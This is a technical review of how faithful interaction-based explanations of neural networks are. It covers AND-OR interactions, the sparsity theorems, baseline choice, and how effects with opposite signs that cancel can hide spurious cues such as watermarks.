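*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) introduced Integrated Hessians, which uses derivatives as well as masked outputs, so the eight outputs for the dog don't determine its answer. It applies Integrated Gradients twice. The first pass gives each feature a score, and the second measures how much each feature contributed to that score, using the network's second derivatives along the path from baseline to input. For the product x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), the second pass splits each feature's score of ½ into two quarters. The pair gets ½ and each feature keeps ¼, although neither has any effect alone. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek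 and Fumagalli, 2026) shows the same problem in x₁ + x₁x₂², where 5/9 of the joint term goes to the single-feature scores. Baniecki and colleagues also note that the method's second derivatives vanish in standard ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear, although Janizek and colleagues present it as independent of architecture. Users therefore have to alter such a network before applying the method, and the explanation describes the altered version.

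*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) introduces Archipelago, which first decides which features interact and then assigns scores. For each pair, it calculates the interaction once with everything else masked and once with everything else visible, then averages the squares of the two results. It merges interacting pairs that share a feature into one group and gives each group the score v(A) − v(∅), the output when only that group is visible minus the fully masked output. This score includes all the AND interactions inside the group, so "bad" and "awful" get a negative score together. Shapley-Taylor gives that pair a positive score because the second word adds less than it would alone. Tsang and colleagues argue that people expect the negative score. The number of model runs grows only with the square of the number of features, but merging can hide differences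 between pairs. In the dog example, with each feature either on or off, ES has interactions of 2 and 0 in the two contexts, while EW and SW have 0 and −2. All three pairs get a strength of 2, so Archipelago merges everything into one group with a score of 4.

### Fewer than 2ⁿ model runs

The index formulas require all 2ⁿ outputs. To avoid this for text, Dhamdhere and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to choose a few influential words and calculated interactions only among those. This is a reasonable way to reduce computation, but a feature whose effects nearly cancel can score close to zero and be discarded before its interactions are calculated.

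Some recent work speeds up the arithmetic without reducing the number of model runs. Kim and Lee (2026), in *TT-FSI*, noticed that the correction in Faith-Shap depends only on the sizes of the sets. They can therefore process the features one at a time while tracking two counts, and avoid the enormous matrix that existing software builds. They calculated exact Faith-Shap scores for 20 features in under ten seconds, up to 280 times as fast as their baseline and with up to 290 times less memory. Their method still requires running the model on all 1,048,576 masked inputs first.

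Running the model on only some of the masked inputs requires an assumption about its outputs on the rest. In *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2026), Heidari, Li and Rabusseau assume that a tensor network can approximate the model well. A tensor network stores a huge table as a chain or tree of small tables that multiply together. After fitting the network, they can compute a pairwise interaction with 4(n−1) evaluations of the small tables instead of a sweep through all the subsets. On tabular datasets, they report that their method runs 25 to 1,000 times as fast as KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method, at comparable accuracy. If the fitted network is within ε of the model on every masked input, the error is at most 2ε for Shapley values, 4ε for pairwise interactions and 2ᵏ·ε for interactions of order k. Checking that condition would take all 2ⁿ model runs.

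Sparse recovery instead assumes that only a few effects are large. A moderate number of well-chosen masked inputs can then be enough to find them, much as compressed sensing rebuilds a signal from few measurements. SPEX (Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach for language models. Its successor, ProxySPEX (Butler and colleagues, 2025), fits decision trees to a sample of masked outputs and extracts the interactions from the trees. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* that this extraction can take time proportional to 4 to the power of the tree's depth, which forces ProxySPEX to discard terms. ProxySPEX's results also describe the trees, which may differ from the model.

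Thies and colleagues' own method, ProxySHAP, addresses both problems. It too fits trees to sampled outputs, but it calculates the interactions leaf by leaf, in time that grows with the size of the trees. It can then correct its estimates using the differences between the trees' predictions and the real outputs. This correction is noisy for larger sets of features. For sets of k out of n features, the bound on its variance grows as nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of runs, so the paper recommends it mainly for fewer than 30 features.

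ProxySHAP was tested on 54 datasets covering tables, images, text, graphs and image–text pairs, some with more than 1,000 features. Error was measured as the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of the squared true interactions. ProxySHAP had lower error than the earlier estimators, often by several orders of magnitude. Many of the explained tabular models were boosted trees, which may favour a tree-based method, but the advantage also held for vision transformers and other models without trees.

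The vision-language test is closer to what a search for spurious cues would need. Thies and colleagues explained the scores that CLIP, a model that rates how well a caption fits an image, gave to 200 image–caption pairs. Each pair had about 60 to 72 features, counting image patches and words, and so at least 10¹⁸ possible masked versions. They ran CLIP on between 1,000 and 100,000 of these. They estimated a pairwise relative of Faith-Shap that gives every masked version equal weight. True values were not available at this size, so they added and removed features in the order given by the explanation and measured how CLIP's score changed. ProxySHAP did better than both ProxySPEX and the original regression method, and the correction made it about ten times slower without improving the result.

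An explanation gets a high score on that test by ranking influential features well under masking, which doesn't confirm any particular interaction. The trees also give a set of features an interaction of exactly zero unless all of them occur on one path from a tree's root to a leaf, so without the correction, no set larger than the tree's depth can appear. A joint effect that rarely shows up in the sampled inputs could be missing for the same reason, and the pairwise scores wouldn't reveal the omission.

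## Does reproducing every masked output make the explanation faithful?

Reproducing every masked output does not by itself make an explanation faithful. Universal matching holds for any table of 2ⁿ outputs, so a perfect match is no evidence of how a network computed them. Chen and colleagues, who prove the property for AND and OR interactions combined, call it "still not the ultimate guarantee" of faithfulness. But Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* that a close match from very few interactions does demonstrate faithfulness.

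Zhang's group bases its case on more than matching the masked outputs. It also finds that a few effects are usually enough to approximate those outputs, and that many of the same effects recur in other inputs and other networks. These are claims about trained networks that could have turned out false.

### The proponents' evidence

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported how many AND and OR effects were salient in four image classifiers, a range of language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and PointNet, which classifies 3D shapes given as clouds of points. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 sentences and 100 motorbike shapes. An input with ten features has 2,048 possible effects. On average, only 10.2 to 79.1 of them were salient, depending on the model, and larger models did not have noticeably more salient effects.

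They then kept the 100 largest effects for each input, added a constant to correct the average, and rebuilt all the masked outputs. The R² was 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match, so the typical error was about 5% of the standard deviation of an input's masked outputs. Using 100 effects to reproduce 1,024 outputs is a real compression. It would be useful to compare this with a plain list of all ten single features and all 45 pairs, which has only 55 terms.

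To test transfer between inputs, Zhang and colleagues labelled nine parts of each face in 50 photographs of people with glasses, from the CelebA dataset, and nine parts of each motorbike, from ShapeNet. They made a dictionary of the 100 sets of parts that were most often salient. It covered 83.0% of the salient interactions in an average face and 68.7% of those in an average motorbike. If every set were equally likely to be salient, 100 entries would cover about 10%. They apparently counted the frequencies on the same images they scored, which would inflate the coverage somewhat, but hardly enough to explain the gap.

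Li and Zhang had done a similar test in their 2023 paper on symbolic concepts, and they also checked the direction of each effect. A recurring interaction usually pushed the output the same way in more than 80% of the inputs where it was salient (the lowest possible score is 50%). They also trained small networks to work out a device's location from wireless signal strengths. Fewer interactions transferred when they randomized more of the training labels or added more noise to the inputs, so the measure does depend on whether the data contain regular patterns to learn.

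Li and Zhang tested whether interactions transfer between networks by comparing pairs trained for the same task. Some pairs had different architectures, and others differed only in their random starting weights. Between 50% and 95% of one network's salient interactions were also salient in the other, and those with the strongest effects transferred best. Random sets of the same size overlapped by less than 5%.

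The group also points to the properties that the AND effect inherits from game theory. Ren and colleagues list one of them in their 2024 paper on training dynamics. If a function does nothing except add a number c whenever all the features in a set T are visible, it has exactly one interaction, with effect c on T. The formula can therefore recover an AND relation from a function that contains nothing else, but this property does not show whether a trained network consists of such relations.

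### What the sparsity theorem proves

Zhang's group also has a theorem about why the lists are short. The 2026 version looks only at averages. Let v̄(k) be the average output over all masked versions with exactly k of the n features visible, scaled so that the fully masked input scores 0 and the complete input scores less than 1. There are two conditions:

- *Monotonicity.* v̄(k) increases with k, so the network becomes more confident on average as more of the input becomes visible.
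- *Smoothness.* The gain from one more visible feature changes only slowly: |v̄(k+2) − 2v̄(k+1) + v̄(k)| ≤ C/n, for some constant C.

The number of salient interactions is then at most

U = M/(ηε)

where ε is the threshold for an effect to be salient. M is the smallest total of net effects, added up order by order, that can reproduce the averages to within ε. The factor η adjusts for positive and negative effects that cancel within an order. The logic is that of a budget: if every salient effect uses up more than ε, a limited total can pay for only so many of them.

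An earlier version, in the 2023 paper on sparse primitives by Ren and colleagues, had three conditions. There were no interactions above some order, the averages rose as before, and they did not fall too steeply under masking. That paper includes a test on 1,000 sentences with three language models, counting an effect as salient if it exceeded 5% of the largest one:

| Model | Sentences with rising averages | Salient interactions in those sentences | Salient interactions in the others | Upper bound from the theorem |
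|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.9% | 29 | 43 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.5% | 51 | 80 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.5% | 30 | 66 | 184 |

The bound is six to seven times the real count but well below the 1,024 possible AND effects. Sentences that break the condition have longer lists, though these are still short. So the conditions are sufficient for sparsity but not necessary, and something the theorem doesn't cover must be keeping those lists short.

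The bound also depends on η, which nobody has derived. Zhang and colleagues measured it on real networks, but measuring it for an image requires the full list of effects, and with that list one could count the salient effects directly. They also report the 95th percentile of M over 10,000 randomly drawn sequences of averages, so the result covers most sequences but doesn't guarantee the worst case.

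A bigger limitation is that averages don't show which features matter. Consider two networks that receive ten patches of a chest X-ray, one of which shows the hospital's metal token. The first network outputs 1 if the token is visible and 0 otherwise, while the second adds 0.1 for every visible patch. With k patches visible, the average output is k/10 for both, because the token is among the visible patches in k out of ten cases. Both networks meet both conditions perfectly and have short lists, even though only the first relies on the token alone. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect a short list, but it doesn't justify trusting the interactions listed.

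### Short lists depend on the vocabulary

Ren and colleagues also describe five situations in which interactions are not sparse, such as outputs with random noise and outputs that follow a periodic function. The clearest is parity, where the output is +1 if an odd number of features are visible and −1 if an even number are. An AND interaction of order k has an effect of +2ᵏ or −2ᵏ. With ten features, all 1,024 effects are nonzero, and the largest is 1,024 times the size of any output. The effects still add up to the correct output for every masked input.

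This list is a poor explanation of "odd or even". In a different notation, the rule needs only one term. If each visible feature is written as −1 and each masked one as +1, the rule is the product of the ten numbers with its sign reversed. Ren and colleagues reasonably reply that parity is not a typical classification task, but the example still shows that a long list doesn't imply a complicated network. A short list shows that the network's outputs are easy to write with ANDs and ORs, which is informative, but it doesn't show that the network computes with them.

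### One function, several explanations

Even within that vocabulary, the list isn't unique. The full example from Chen and colleagues is a function of five features that are each 0 or 1:

f = (x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃) + (x₂ AND x₃) + (x₃ AND x₄) + (x₄ OR x₅)

As written, the function has four effects of 1. With AND interactions alone it has six, because the OR is replaced by an effect of 1 for x₄, another for x₅, and an effect of −1 for the pair. Both lists reproduce all 32 outputs, but x₄ and x₅ are substitutes in the first, whereas in the second each has its own effect and the two seem to interfere with each other.

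The number γ, which divides each output between the AND side and the OR side, can take any value until a penalty is added. The sparsity penalty favors the first list here, because its absolute effects add up to 4 and those in the second add up to 6. But the penalty doesn't always distinguish between explanations, as in the watermarked dog example. A smaller example is x₁ + x₂, which can be written as two single-feature effects of 1 or as (x₁ AND x₂) + (x₁ OR x₂), which has one AND effect and one OR effect, both on the pair. Both versions have two terms and a penalty of 2.

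Chen and colleagues found that this ambiguity matters in practice. They fitted interactions twice for a sentence given to BERT, a language model they used to classify film reviews as positive or negative, changing only the starting values of γ. They kept the 100 strongest AND interactions and the 100 strongest OR interactions from each run, and the two runs shared only 21% of them. If the sentence had ten features, two random choices of 100 feature sets would overlap by about 10%. Some of the disagreement could come from interactions with tiny effects, since there are often fewer than 100 salient interactions, but even the top five differed.

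Chen and colleagues' remedy is to explain several networks at once. For each set of features, the penalty counts only the set's largest absolute effect in any of the networks. If a set already has a strong effect in one network, it can have the same effect in the others without increasing this penalty. A smaller, ordinary penalty on all the effects stops the fit from spreading one strong effect over many weak ones. The values of γ must also be similar across the networks. They tried this on three pairs of networks, which were two sizes of BERT, two larger language models, and two classifiers of handwritten digits. The networks in each pair had more interactions in common than under separate fits, and the lists of interactions were slightly longer.

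Fitting the lists jointly makes them more stable, but the explanation of network A then depends on which network B the experimenter chose as its partner. Chen and colleagues regard interactions that only one network has as overfitted or out of distribution. This is a sensible way to look for common knowledge, but it is awkward for faithfulness, because someone inspecting network A needs to see the faults peculiar to it, and the joint penalty is larger for such effects.

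### What agreement between networks can show

The same problem affects the evidence from transfer between networks. Interactions are calculated from outputs, so two networks that give similar outputs on all the masked versions will have similar interactions, whatever happens inside them. If no output differs by more than δ, an AND interaction of order k can differ by at most 2ᵏ·δ for a given split. Low-order interactions should therefore agree best between networks. Chen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both find this pattern, but part of it follows from the formula.

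The joint fit also raises doubt about the more recent results. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared two pairs of language models and found that their first- and second-order interactions overlapped most. They write that they followed Chen and colleagues' procedure for extracting shared interactions. If that included the joint penalty, the penalty would have produced some of the agreement they measured. Li and Zhang's 2023 comparison predates the joint method, so it does not have this problem.

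Lou and colleagues give the most detailed numbers on how many interactions language models share. They compared many open models in pairs, taking ten words from each prompt as features and choosing a next word that both models considered likely. An interaction counted as shared if both models had it with the same sign. Per prediction, 2 to 22 interactions were shared and 58 to 78 were not. But the shared ones were stronger on average, and among the more advanced models they accounted for 61% to 77% of the score.

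That percentage overstates how much the models' explanations overlap, because it compares the net effect of the shared interactions with the net effect of the others. If a model has unshared effects of +3 and −3, they add up to zero, although its explanation contains both. Most of the interactions on each list are specific to one model, and the percentage is high partly because their effects cancel. Lou and colleagues interpret these unshared interactions as something like noise, but they could also be real differences between the models or products of the fit.

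If the agreement is genuine, it would show that the networks respond to the same regularities in the data, which is some evidence that the interactions do more than re-encode each network's outputs. It would not show that those regularities are the right ones. A spurious cue that predicts the label well should pass every transfer test in this section. For example, two networks trained on the same X-rays could both learn the metal token, and its effect would recur across scans and networks.

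### The baseline changes the answer

Each list also depends on what the experimenter puts in place of a masked feature. For f = x₁·x₂ at the point (1, 1), three baselines give three different explanations:

| Baseline | Constant | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (½, ½) | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |

In the first two rows, the effect shifts from the pair to x₂ alone, as described above. With the baseline (½, ½), a single multiplication becomes four effects. Each list of effects exactly reproduces the masked outputs for its own baseline, so we can't use a matching test to choose the baseline.

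Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*. They consider a product of terms (xⱼ − δⱼ), which is zero whenever any feature j takes the value δⱼ. There is a single interaction if every feature's baseline equals its δⱼ, but there can be up to 2ᵐ if m of the baseline values differ from δⱼ.

In one paper's example, f = w·(x₁ − 2)·(x₂ − 3) is explained at the point (3, 4), where the output is w. The baseline (2, 3) gives a single pair interaction of w and Shapley values of w/2 each. The baseline (1, 1) gives a constant of 2w, single-feature effects of −4w and −3w, and a pair interaction of 6w, so the Shapley values are −w and 0. A user would conclude from these values that the first feature counts against the output and the second doesn't matter, although the two features contribute equally.

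One proposed method chooses the baseline that gives the fewest salient interactions. In practice, it trains the baseline values to keep low-order effects small, because a wrong baseline usually breaks one high-order interaction into many low-order ones. The method recovered about 98% of the baseline values on 100 artificial functions with known answers, and 87% to 92% on a harder set from another paper.

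The experimenters wrote the artificial functions themselves, so a correct baseline existed. For a photograph, nobody knows the correct baseline, or whether there is one. The criterion also makes the sparsity evidence partly circular. If we choose a baseline because it gives a short list, the list's length is no longer independent evidence about the network.

### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

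Masking can also create patterns that weren't there. In an example from Ren and colleagues, covering a bird's forehead, eyes and beak in black may form a black line, and the network then responds to that line. Blurring, by contrast, doesn't fully remove what it covers. When the forehead is blurred, some of the combined effect of forehead, eyes and beak remains, and the formula assigns it to the eyes and beak alone.

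Researchers measured two problems with masking, old patterns that survive it and new patterns that it creates, on 20 handwritten digits from MNIST and 20 small photographs from CIFAR-10. They masked random parts of each image, added up the absolute values of the interactions that remained, subtracted the total for pure noise, and divided the result by the total for the original image. A low ratio means that masking removed most of the old patterns and created few new ones.

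| What replaces the masked part | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| The average value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| A blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Values that are likely given the visible part | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| The learned baseline | 0.22 | 0.12 |

With zeros as the baseline on MNIST, the masked images had more interaction strength than the originals, even after the subtraction. The average value was the best of the conventional baselines on MNIST and the worst on CIFAR-10, so there is no safe default. The learned baseline did best on both datasets. However, Ren and colleagues had trained it to reduce a closely related quantity, and they tested only 20 images per dataset.

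These problems affect some interactions more than others. The AND effect of a single feature compares the network's output on a fully masked input with its output when only that feature is visible. The lowest-order AND effects, which agree best between networks, therefore come from the least natural inputs. Zhang and colleagues mask images less severely, leaving most of the feature map visible, but their explanation cannot include anything in the visible part.

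Replacing the masked part with something plausible keeps the input closer to real data. But as Sarpong and Commey explain, this answers a different question from using a fixed baseline, and the two approaches agree only when the features are independent. The difference could be serious for spurious cues. Covering the corner of a chest X-ray with a black square would at least remove the metal token there. A model that fills in the corner using the rest of the scan may put the token back, if the rest of the scan makes it clear which hospital took it. Masking the token would then hardly change the network's output, and the token would seem not to matter.

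### The authors' concession, and outside checks

In *Towards the first principles of explaining DNNs*, Zhou, Ren and Zhang (2025) discuss whether interactions could serve as a first-principles explanation of a network. Zhang and colleagues (2026) also treat interactions as the network's primitive inference patterns, but in their discussion section they write that AND–OR interactions are "not the only possible representation" and that a network may encode other types of pattern. They add that their method projects whatever the network does onto the space of interactions, which fits their admission that the explanation and the network's function are not fully equivalent.

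"Projection" seems the right word for these explanations. Like a map of the Earth, they can be accurate and useful while distorting some things in ways their users need to know about. The interactions are a good summary of how one output responds to one kind of masking. However, showing that they match the masked outputs, are few in number and transfer is not enough to establish that they are the network's own reasoning.

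Independent replications of the main figures are hard to find, although some may exist. Most of the counts and overlaps, and several of the sharpest objections to them, come from papers that Zhang co-wrote. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) also reports about 50 interactions per sample across different networks and tasks. That count comes from the same AND–OR model, so it supports the claim that the lists are short but doesn't test whether they are faithful. SPEX and ProxySPEX, from other teams, also assume short lists. Sarpong and Commey, like Kumar and colleagues, criticize masking and feature attribution in general, not AND–OR interactions specifically.

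## How can cancelling interactions hide a pattern?

A pattern can be hidden when its effects have opposite signs and people look only at the total. In the watermarked photograph of a dog, the watermark raises the output from 0 to 2 when the ear and the snout are masked. But when they are visible, the output is 4 with or without the watermark, so anyone who tests the watermark by masking only it will conclude that the network ignores it.

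Only two of the AND interactions that contain the watermark W are nonzero. W alone contributes +2, and the ear, snout and watermark together contribute −2. When the dog is complete, these two effects cancel. Masking either the ear or the snout removes the −2 and leaves the +2. Such a network would classify a watermarked dog correctly and appear to do so for the right reasons. But the watermark would probably also push it towards "dog" on a picture of something else, if the network responds to that picture as it does to a masked dog.

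The net effect is the sum of the signed effects, here 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 − 2 = 4. The gross effect is the sum of their absolute values, which is 8. A large gap between the two means there is a lot of cancellation, but it doesn't show which features are involved or why.

### Which summaries hide the cue

Masking one feature removes every interaction that contains it, so the change in the output depends only on the sum of those interactions. The Shapley value splits each interaction equally among its features. The watermark's Shapley value is 4/3, so a Shapley heatmap would reveal a cue that masking the watermark alone misses.

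Other combinations of effects can also give a pattern a Shapley value of zero even though it affects the output. Suppose an image contains an object O with an effect of +3 and a printed label P with an effect of +1, and the pair has an interaction of −2, so the full output is 2. The Shapley value of P is 1 − 2/2 = 0, so the label would be blank on a heatmap, although masking it raises the output from 2 to 3. The label raises the output by 1 when it is alone and lowers it by 1 when the object is visible, and the Shapley value averages these two effects.

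Both tests can also miss a cue. Suppose the left and right lungs in a chest X-ray each have an effect of +1 on the output. The metal token T has no effect by itself, but it has an interaction of +3 with the left lung and −3 with the right. Masking only the token doesn't change the output, and the token's Shapley value is 3/2 − 3/2 = 0. Its influence appears only when one lung is masked. Adding the token to the left lung alone raises the output from 1 to 4, and adding it to the right lung alone lowers the output from 1 to −2. This network is contrived, but the definition of interactions allows it.

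| | Watermark W | Label P | Token T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with everything visible | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Output with this feature masked | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Change when only this feature is visible | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 4/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Net effect of all interactions at orders 1, 2 and 3 | 4, 2, −2 | 4, −2 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Interactions that contain this feature | +2, −2 | +1, −2 | +3, −3 |

None of the three cues is visible in the output alone. Sums by order don't identify any features, and net sums also make the X-ray network appear to have no pairwise interactions. Papers from Zhang's group usually plot the positive and negative effects at each order separately, or add up their absolute values, and either plot would show the strong effects at order 2. The full list of signed effects shows the cue in all three cases. A shortcut is to add up the absolute effects of all the interactions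 that contain a feature, which gives 4 for the watermark, 3 for the label and 6 for the token.

Oh classifies how a feature acts by comparing its effect alone with its effect when everything else is visible. With a single baseline, this method would classify the watermark as redundant and the label as reversed, which is a fair description of both. It would classify the token as inactive, because the token's effect is zero in both cases. On eight real tabular datasets, 45% to 57% of the pairs of features with nearly identical Shapley-based scores received different classifications, so features with nearly the same score often behave differently in practice.

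Averaging over many inputs can hide effects in the same way. In a model of medical insurance costs, Oh found that the part of smoking's effect that depends on the other features changes sign at a body-mass index of 30. The positive and negative values would partly cancel in an average over people above and below 30, so Oh reports the average absolute interaction along with the signed average.

A network can also give an input a high score when some of the input's interactions cancel. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025), which treats cancelling high-order interactions as a sign of overfitting, reports that they usually lower a network's confidence. But the network still classified some of these inputs confidently, because they also had many low-order interactions that didn't cancel.

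### When small terms disappear from the list

A list of interactions protects against concealment only if it is complete, and in practice researchers keep only the salient ones. The threshold that Zhang and colleagues use would drop effects below 0.1 if masking all the features changes the output by 5 on average. With ten features, each feature belongs to 512 possible AND sets. If fifty of the sets containing a cue each had an effect of 0.09, they would add up to 4.5, almost the whole change in the output, but the cue would not appear on the list.

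That is an extreme case, and there is some evidence against it. The 100 largest effects closely reproduced the masked outputs, so the discarded terms must usually add up to little. But the closeness of that match is averaged over all the masked versions of many inputs, and a cue that matters in only a few of those versions would barely affect the average. Ren and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on training dynamics, call the small effects "noisy patterns". Most of them may well be noise, but their size alone doesn't prove it.

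### What a negative term can mean

It is tempting to read a negative interaction as evidence against the class. In the dog example, this would mean that the ear, snout and watermark together make the network doubt that it is looking at a dog. The same eight outputs have a simpler description:

v = E + S + 2·[W or (E and S)]

Here each letter is 1 if the feature is visible and 0 if it is masked, and the bracket is 1 if its condition holds. The ear and the snout add 1 each. The network adds another 2 if the watermark, a complete dog, or both are visible. The −2 corrects for counting this 2 twice, so it indicates redundancy, and nothing in the photograph counts against "dog".

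On this reading, the watermark is a substitute for the dog, so removing the watermark from a picture of a complete dog has no effect. An experimenter has to mask part of the dog first to see the watermark's effect.

In other cases, the negative terms come from the types of interaction the explanation uses. Suppose the output is 1 whenever at least one of three features is visible. Describing this with only AND interactions takes seven terms: +1 for each feature, −1 for each pair and +1 for all three. When all three are visible, the net effect is 1 and the gross effect is 7. A single OR interaction would describe the same behaviour with a gross effect of 1, so most of the apparent conflict comes from using only AND interactions.

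Fitting AND and OR interactions together removes this problem for simple ORs but not for the dog example. The dog's rule has an AND nested inside an OR, which no single AND or OR term can express, so no mixture of the two gets the gross effect below 8. An unsuitable baseline can also split one effect into several with opposite signs.

A negative term can also be real opposing evidence. If a classifier scores "dog" and a patch shows a cat's whiskers, the whiskers should lower the score, even when nothing else is visible. The printed label P, however, favours the class when alone and counts against it next to the object. We can't tell from the numbers whether this is a sensible response to context or a fault.

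In their 2023 paper on sparse interactions, Ren and colleagues report interactions between motorbike parts in PointNet++, a network that classifies 3D shapes. The light and front wheel usually had a positive interaction, while the front wheel, back frame and middle frame usually had a negative one. The signs were mostly the same across different motorbikes, so they are unlikely to be noise. The negative interaction seems more likely to reflect redundancy than evidence against the class, because all three parts belong to a motorbike, but the sign of one interaction is not enough to decide.

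Correlated features can be redundant in the data as well as in the network. If an ear and a snout almost always appear together, seeing one provides much of the information that the other would. *InstaSHAP* (2025) distinguishes synergy, where features contribute something jointly, from redundancy, where they share information. It notes that covariance terms can be positive or negative and can mix synergy and redundancy for the same set of features. The Shapley value's equal split makes synergy and redundancy even harder to separate.

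### How noise creates cancelling effects

Cancelling effects can appear even if no pattern is behind them. Suppose the network's output on one masked version of an image happens to be too high by 1. Let B be the set of visible features in that version. The AND interaction of B is then too high by 1, the interactions of all sets that add one feature to B are too low by 1, those of sets that add two are too high by 1, and so on. If the image has ten features and B contains three of them, this one error changes 2⁷ = 128 interactions, raising half of them and lowering the other half.

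Now suppose that every output has its own independent noise with variance σ². The variances of independent terms add up whatever signs the terms have, which is why an interaction of order m, built from 2ᵐ outputs, has a noise variance of 2ᵐ·σ². Its standard deviation is 2^(m/2)·σ. Ren and colleagues use this result in their theory of training. High-order interactions have the noisiest estimates, but the middle orders contain the most sets. The total strength that noise produces at order m is therefore proportional to

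C(n, m) · 2^(m/2)

where C(n, m) is the number of sets with m of the n features. For n = 10, this gives:

| Order | Number of sets | Standard deviation of each effect, in units of σ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.4 | 14 |
| 2 | 45 | 2.0 | 90 |
| 3 | 120 | 2.8 | 339 |
| 4 | 210 | 4.0 | 840 |
| 5 | 252 | 5.7 | 1,426 |
| **6** | **210** | **8.0** | **1,680** |
| 7 | 120 | 11.3 | 1,358 |
| 8 | 45 | 16.0 | 720 |
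| 9 | 10 | 22.6 | 226 |
| 10 | 1 | 32.0 | 32 |

The total peaks at order 6, and orders 5 to 7 account for about two thirds of it. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the expected absolute effect of each interaction is about 0.8 times its standard deviation, and these absolute effects sum to about 5,400σ over all orders. The interactions must still add up to the full output, whose noise is only σ, so almost all of these effects cancel.

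The noise in different interactions isn't independent, because the interactions are computed from some of the same network outputs. The noise in one set's interaction has a correlation of about −0.71 with the noise in the interaction of the same set plus one feature. Noise therefore tends to give neighbouring sets interactions with opposite signs, as redundancy also does. Ren and colleagues assume the interactions are independent to simplify their proof. Their predictions still match the measured distributions over orders quite well, with the noise level chosen to give the best match at each stage of training.

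They also found that networks with random weights, before any training, have most of their interaction strength at medium orders. An untrained network's outputs aren't independent noise, so the calculation above doesn't strictly apply, but the resemblance is a reason to be suspicious when interaction strength is concentrated at medium orders. A simple check is to compute the interactions again with a slightly different baseline or a retrained network. Interactions from a real substitute like the watermark should mostly remain, while those from noise should not.

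The fitting method offers some protection against noise because it can adjust each output slightly to get a shorter list of interactions. These adjustments may remove small irregularities, but larger ones will remain. The adjustments could also remove a small genuine effect.

### How much cancels in trained networks

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported a measurement of cancellation in trained networks. Their coefficient η first adds up the signed effects at each order, separately for AND and OR interactions. It then compares the absolute values of these sums with the gross effect:

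η = Σ (|net AND effect at order k| + |net OR effect at order k|) / gross effect

where the sum runs over all orders k. A value of 1 means that no effects cancel within an order, and 0 means that they all do. The mean was 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image classifiers. It was above 0.1 for more than 96.6% of the inputs to the language models and 86.9% of the inputs to the image classifiers, and the paper interprets this as "limited cancellation".

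This makes sense because they needed η for an upper bound on the number of salient interactions. The bound is inversely proportional to η, so a value of 0.247 makes it about four times as large as it would be without cancellation, and a value near zero would have made it useless.

A value of 0.247 means that about three quarters of the gross strength cancels within orders, which is a lot for someone looking for hidden patterns. If all the effects were at one order and their gross strength were 100, the positive effects would add up to about 62 and the negative ones to about −38. For up to 13% of the inputs to the image classifiers, at least nine tenths of the strength cancelled.

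η doesn't measure cancellation between orders. In the watermark example, the net effects at the three orders are 4, 2 and −2. Their absolute values add up to 8, the same as the gross effect, so η is 1 even though the watermark's two effects cancel completely. The label P and the three-way OR also have an η of 1. The X-ray example has an η of 0.25 because its +3 and −3 are both at order 2. A positive AND effect can also cancel a negative OR effect without changing η.

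The noise calculation shows that η can be well above zero even when the effects cancel almost completely. If the outputs were only independent noise and the list had only AND interactions, η would be about 0.5 for ten features, because noise in shared outputs moves many effects of the same order in the same direction. The gross effect would still be thousands of times the net effect. The fitted lists also contain OR interactions, so this 0.5 can't be fairly compared with the measured values.

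Zhang and colleagues fitted the interactions to make the gross effect as small as the tolerance allowed before they calculated η, so much of the avoidable cancellation, such as that from writing a simple OR with ANDs, should be gone. The rest could still be redundancy that the vocabulary can't express, opposing evidence or noise. The formula also includes the many effects below the threshold. Two thousand effects of 0.01 have a gross effect of 20, so some of the measured cancellation could come from terms too small to list. It would help to calculate η separately for the salient interactions and include cancellation between orders.

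### Opposed parts inside a network

Even a full list of interactions covers only effects that change some masked output. Suppose one part of a network adds 3 to the output whenever the metal token is visible, and another part subtracts 3 under the same conditions. No masked output changes, so the token has no interactions. Finding such a cancellation requires changing the network's components instead of its input.

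Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied three small language models from the Pythia family. Each prompt contained four pairs of numbers, labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, and a fifth pair for the model to label. Wang looked at attention heads, components that take information from other positions in the text and add it to the model's running representation. Some heads, which Wang calls writers, supported the correct label, while others, called cancellers, opposed it.

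Wang fixed which heads were in each group, then removed the groups on 500 new prompts and measured the difference between the log probabilities of the correct and wrong labels. In the smallest model, on one family of rules, setting the eight writers' outputs to zero lowered this difference by 0.25, and setting the six cancellers' outputs to zero raised it by 0.29. Removing all fourteen heads together changed it by 0.00 (95% interval −0.07 to +0.07), so someone who ran only that test would have concluded that the heads hardly mattered.

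The two groups cancelled almost perfectly in only one of the six combinations of model and rule family. In the other five, removing both groups lowered the difference by 0.13 to 0.78. The cancellation also depended on how Wang removed the heads. When Wang replaced each head's output with its average for the task, removing both groups in the first combination lowered the difference by 0.17. The two groups still pushed in opposite directions in all six combinations under both methods.

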